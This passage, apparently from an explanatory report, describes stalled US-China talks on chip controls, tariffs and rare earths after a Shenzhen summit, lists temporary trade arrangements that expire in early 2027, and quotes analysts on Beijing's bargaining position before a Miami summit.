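There is no public sign that the two governments are negotiating over chipmaking equipment. Chips were not mentioned in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the November meeting, CNA reports. The summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology, tariffs or rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that the two sides may want to start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust.

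Several temporary arrangements expire soon after the Miami summit:

| Date | What happens unless the governments act |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce ends and the Affiliates Rule returns |
| 27 January 2027 | China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other minerals to the US returns |
| 17 February 2027 | Foreign data centres need a US licence to keep serving large Chinese customers |

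The January dates come from two-month extensions, which suggests that the two governments want to avoid a new trade war but cannot yet agree on anything lasting. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Beijing has also threatened countermeasures over the new rule on foreign data centres.

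Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing needs to stop the "spiral" of export controls and should "negotiate night and day" before Miami. That need gives Beijing a reason to bargain, but so far it appears to want to exchange minerals and trade for fewer controls. Trump could ask for limits on AI instead, but he has shown no interest in them.
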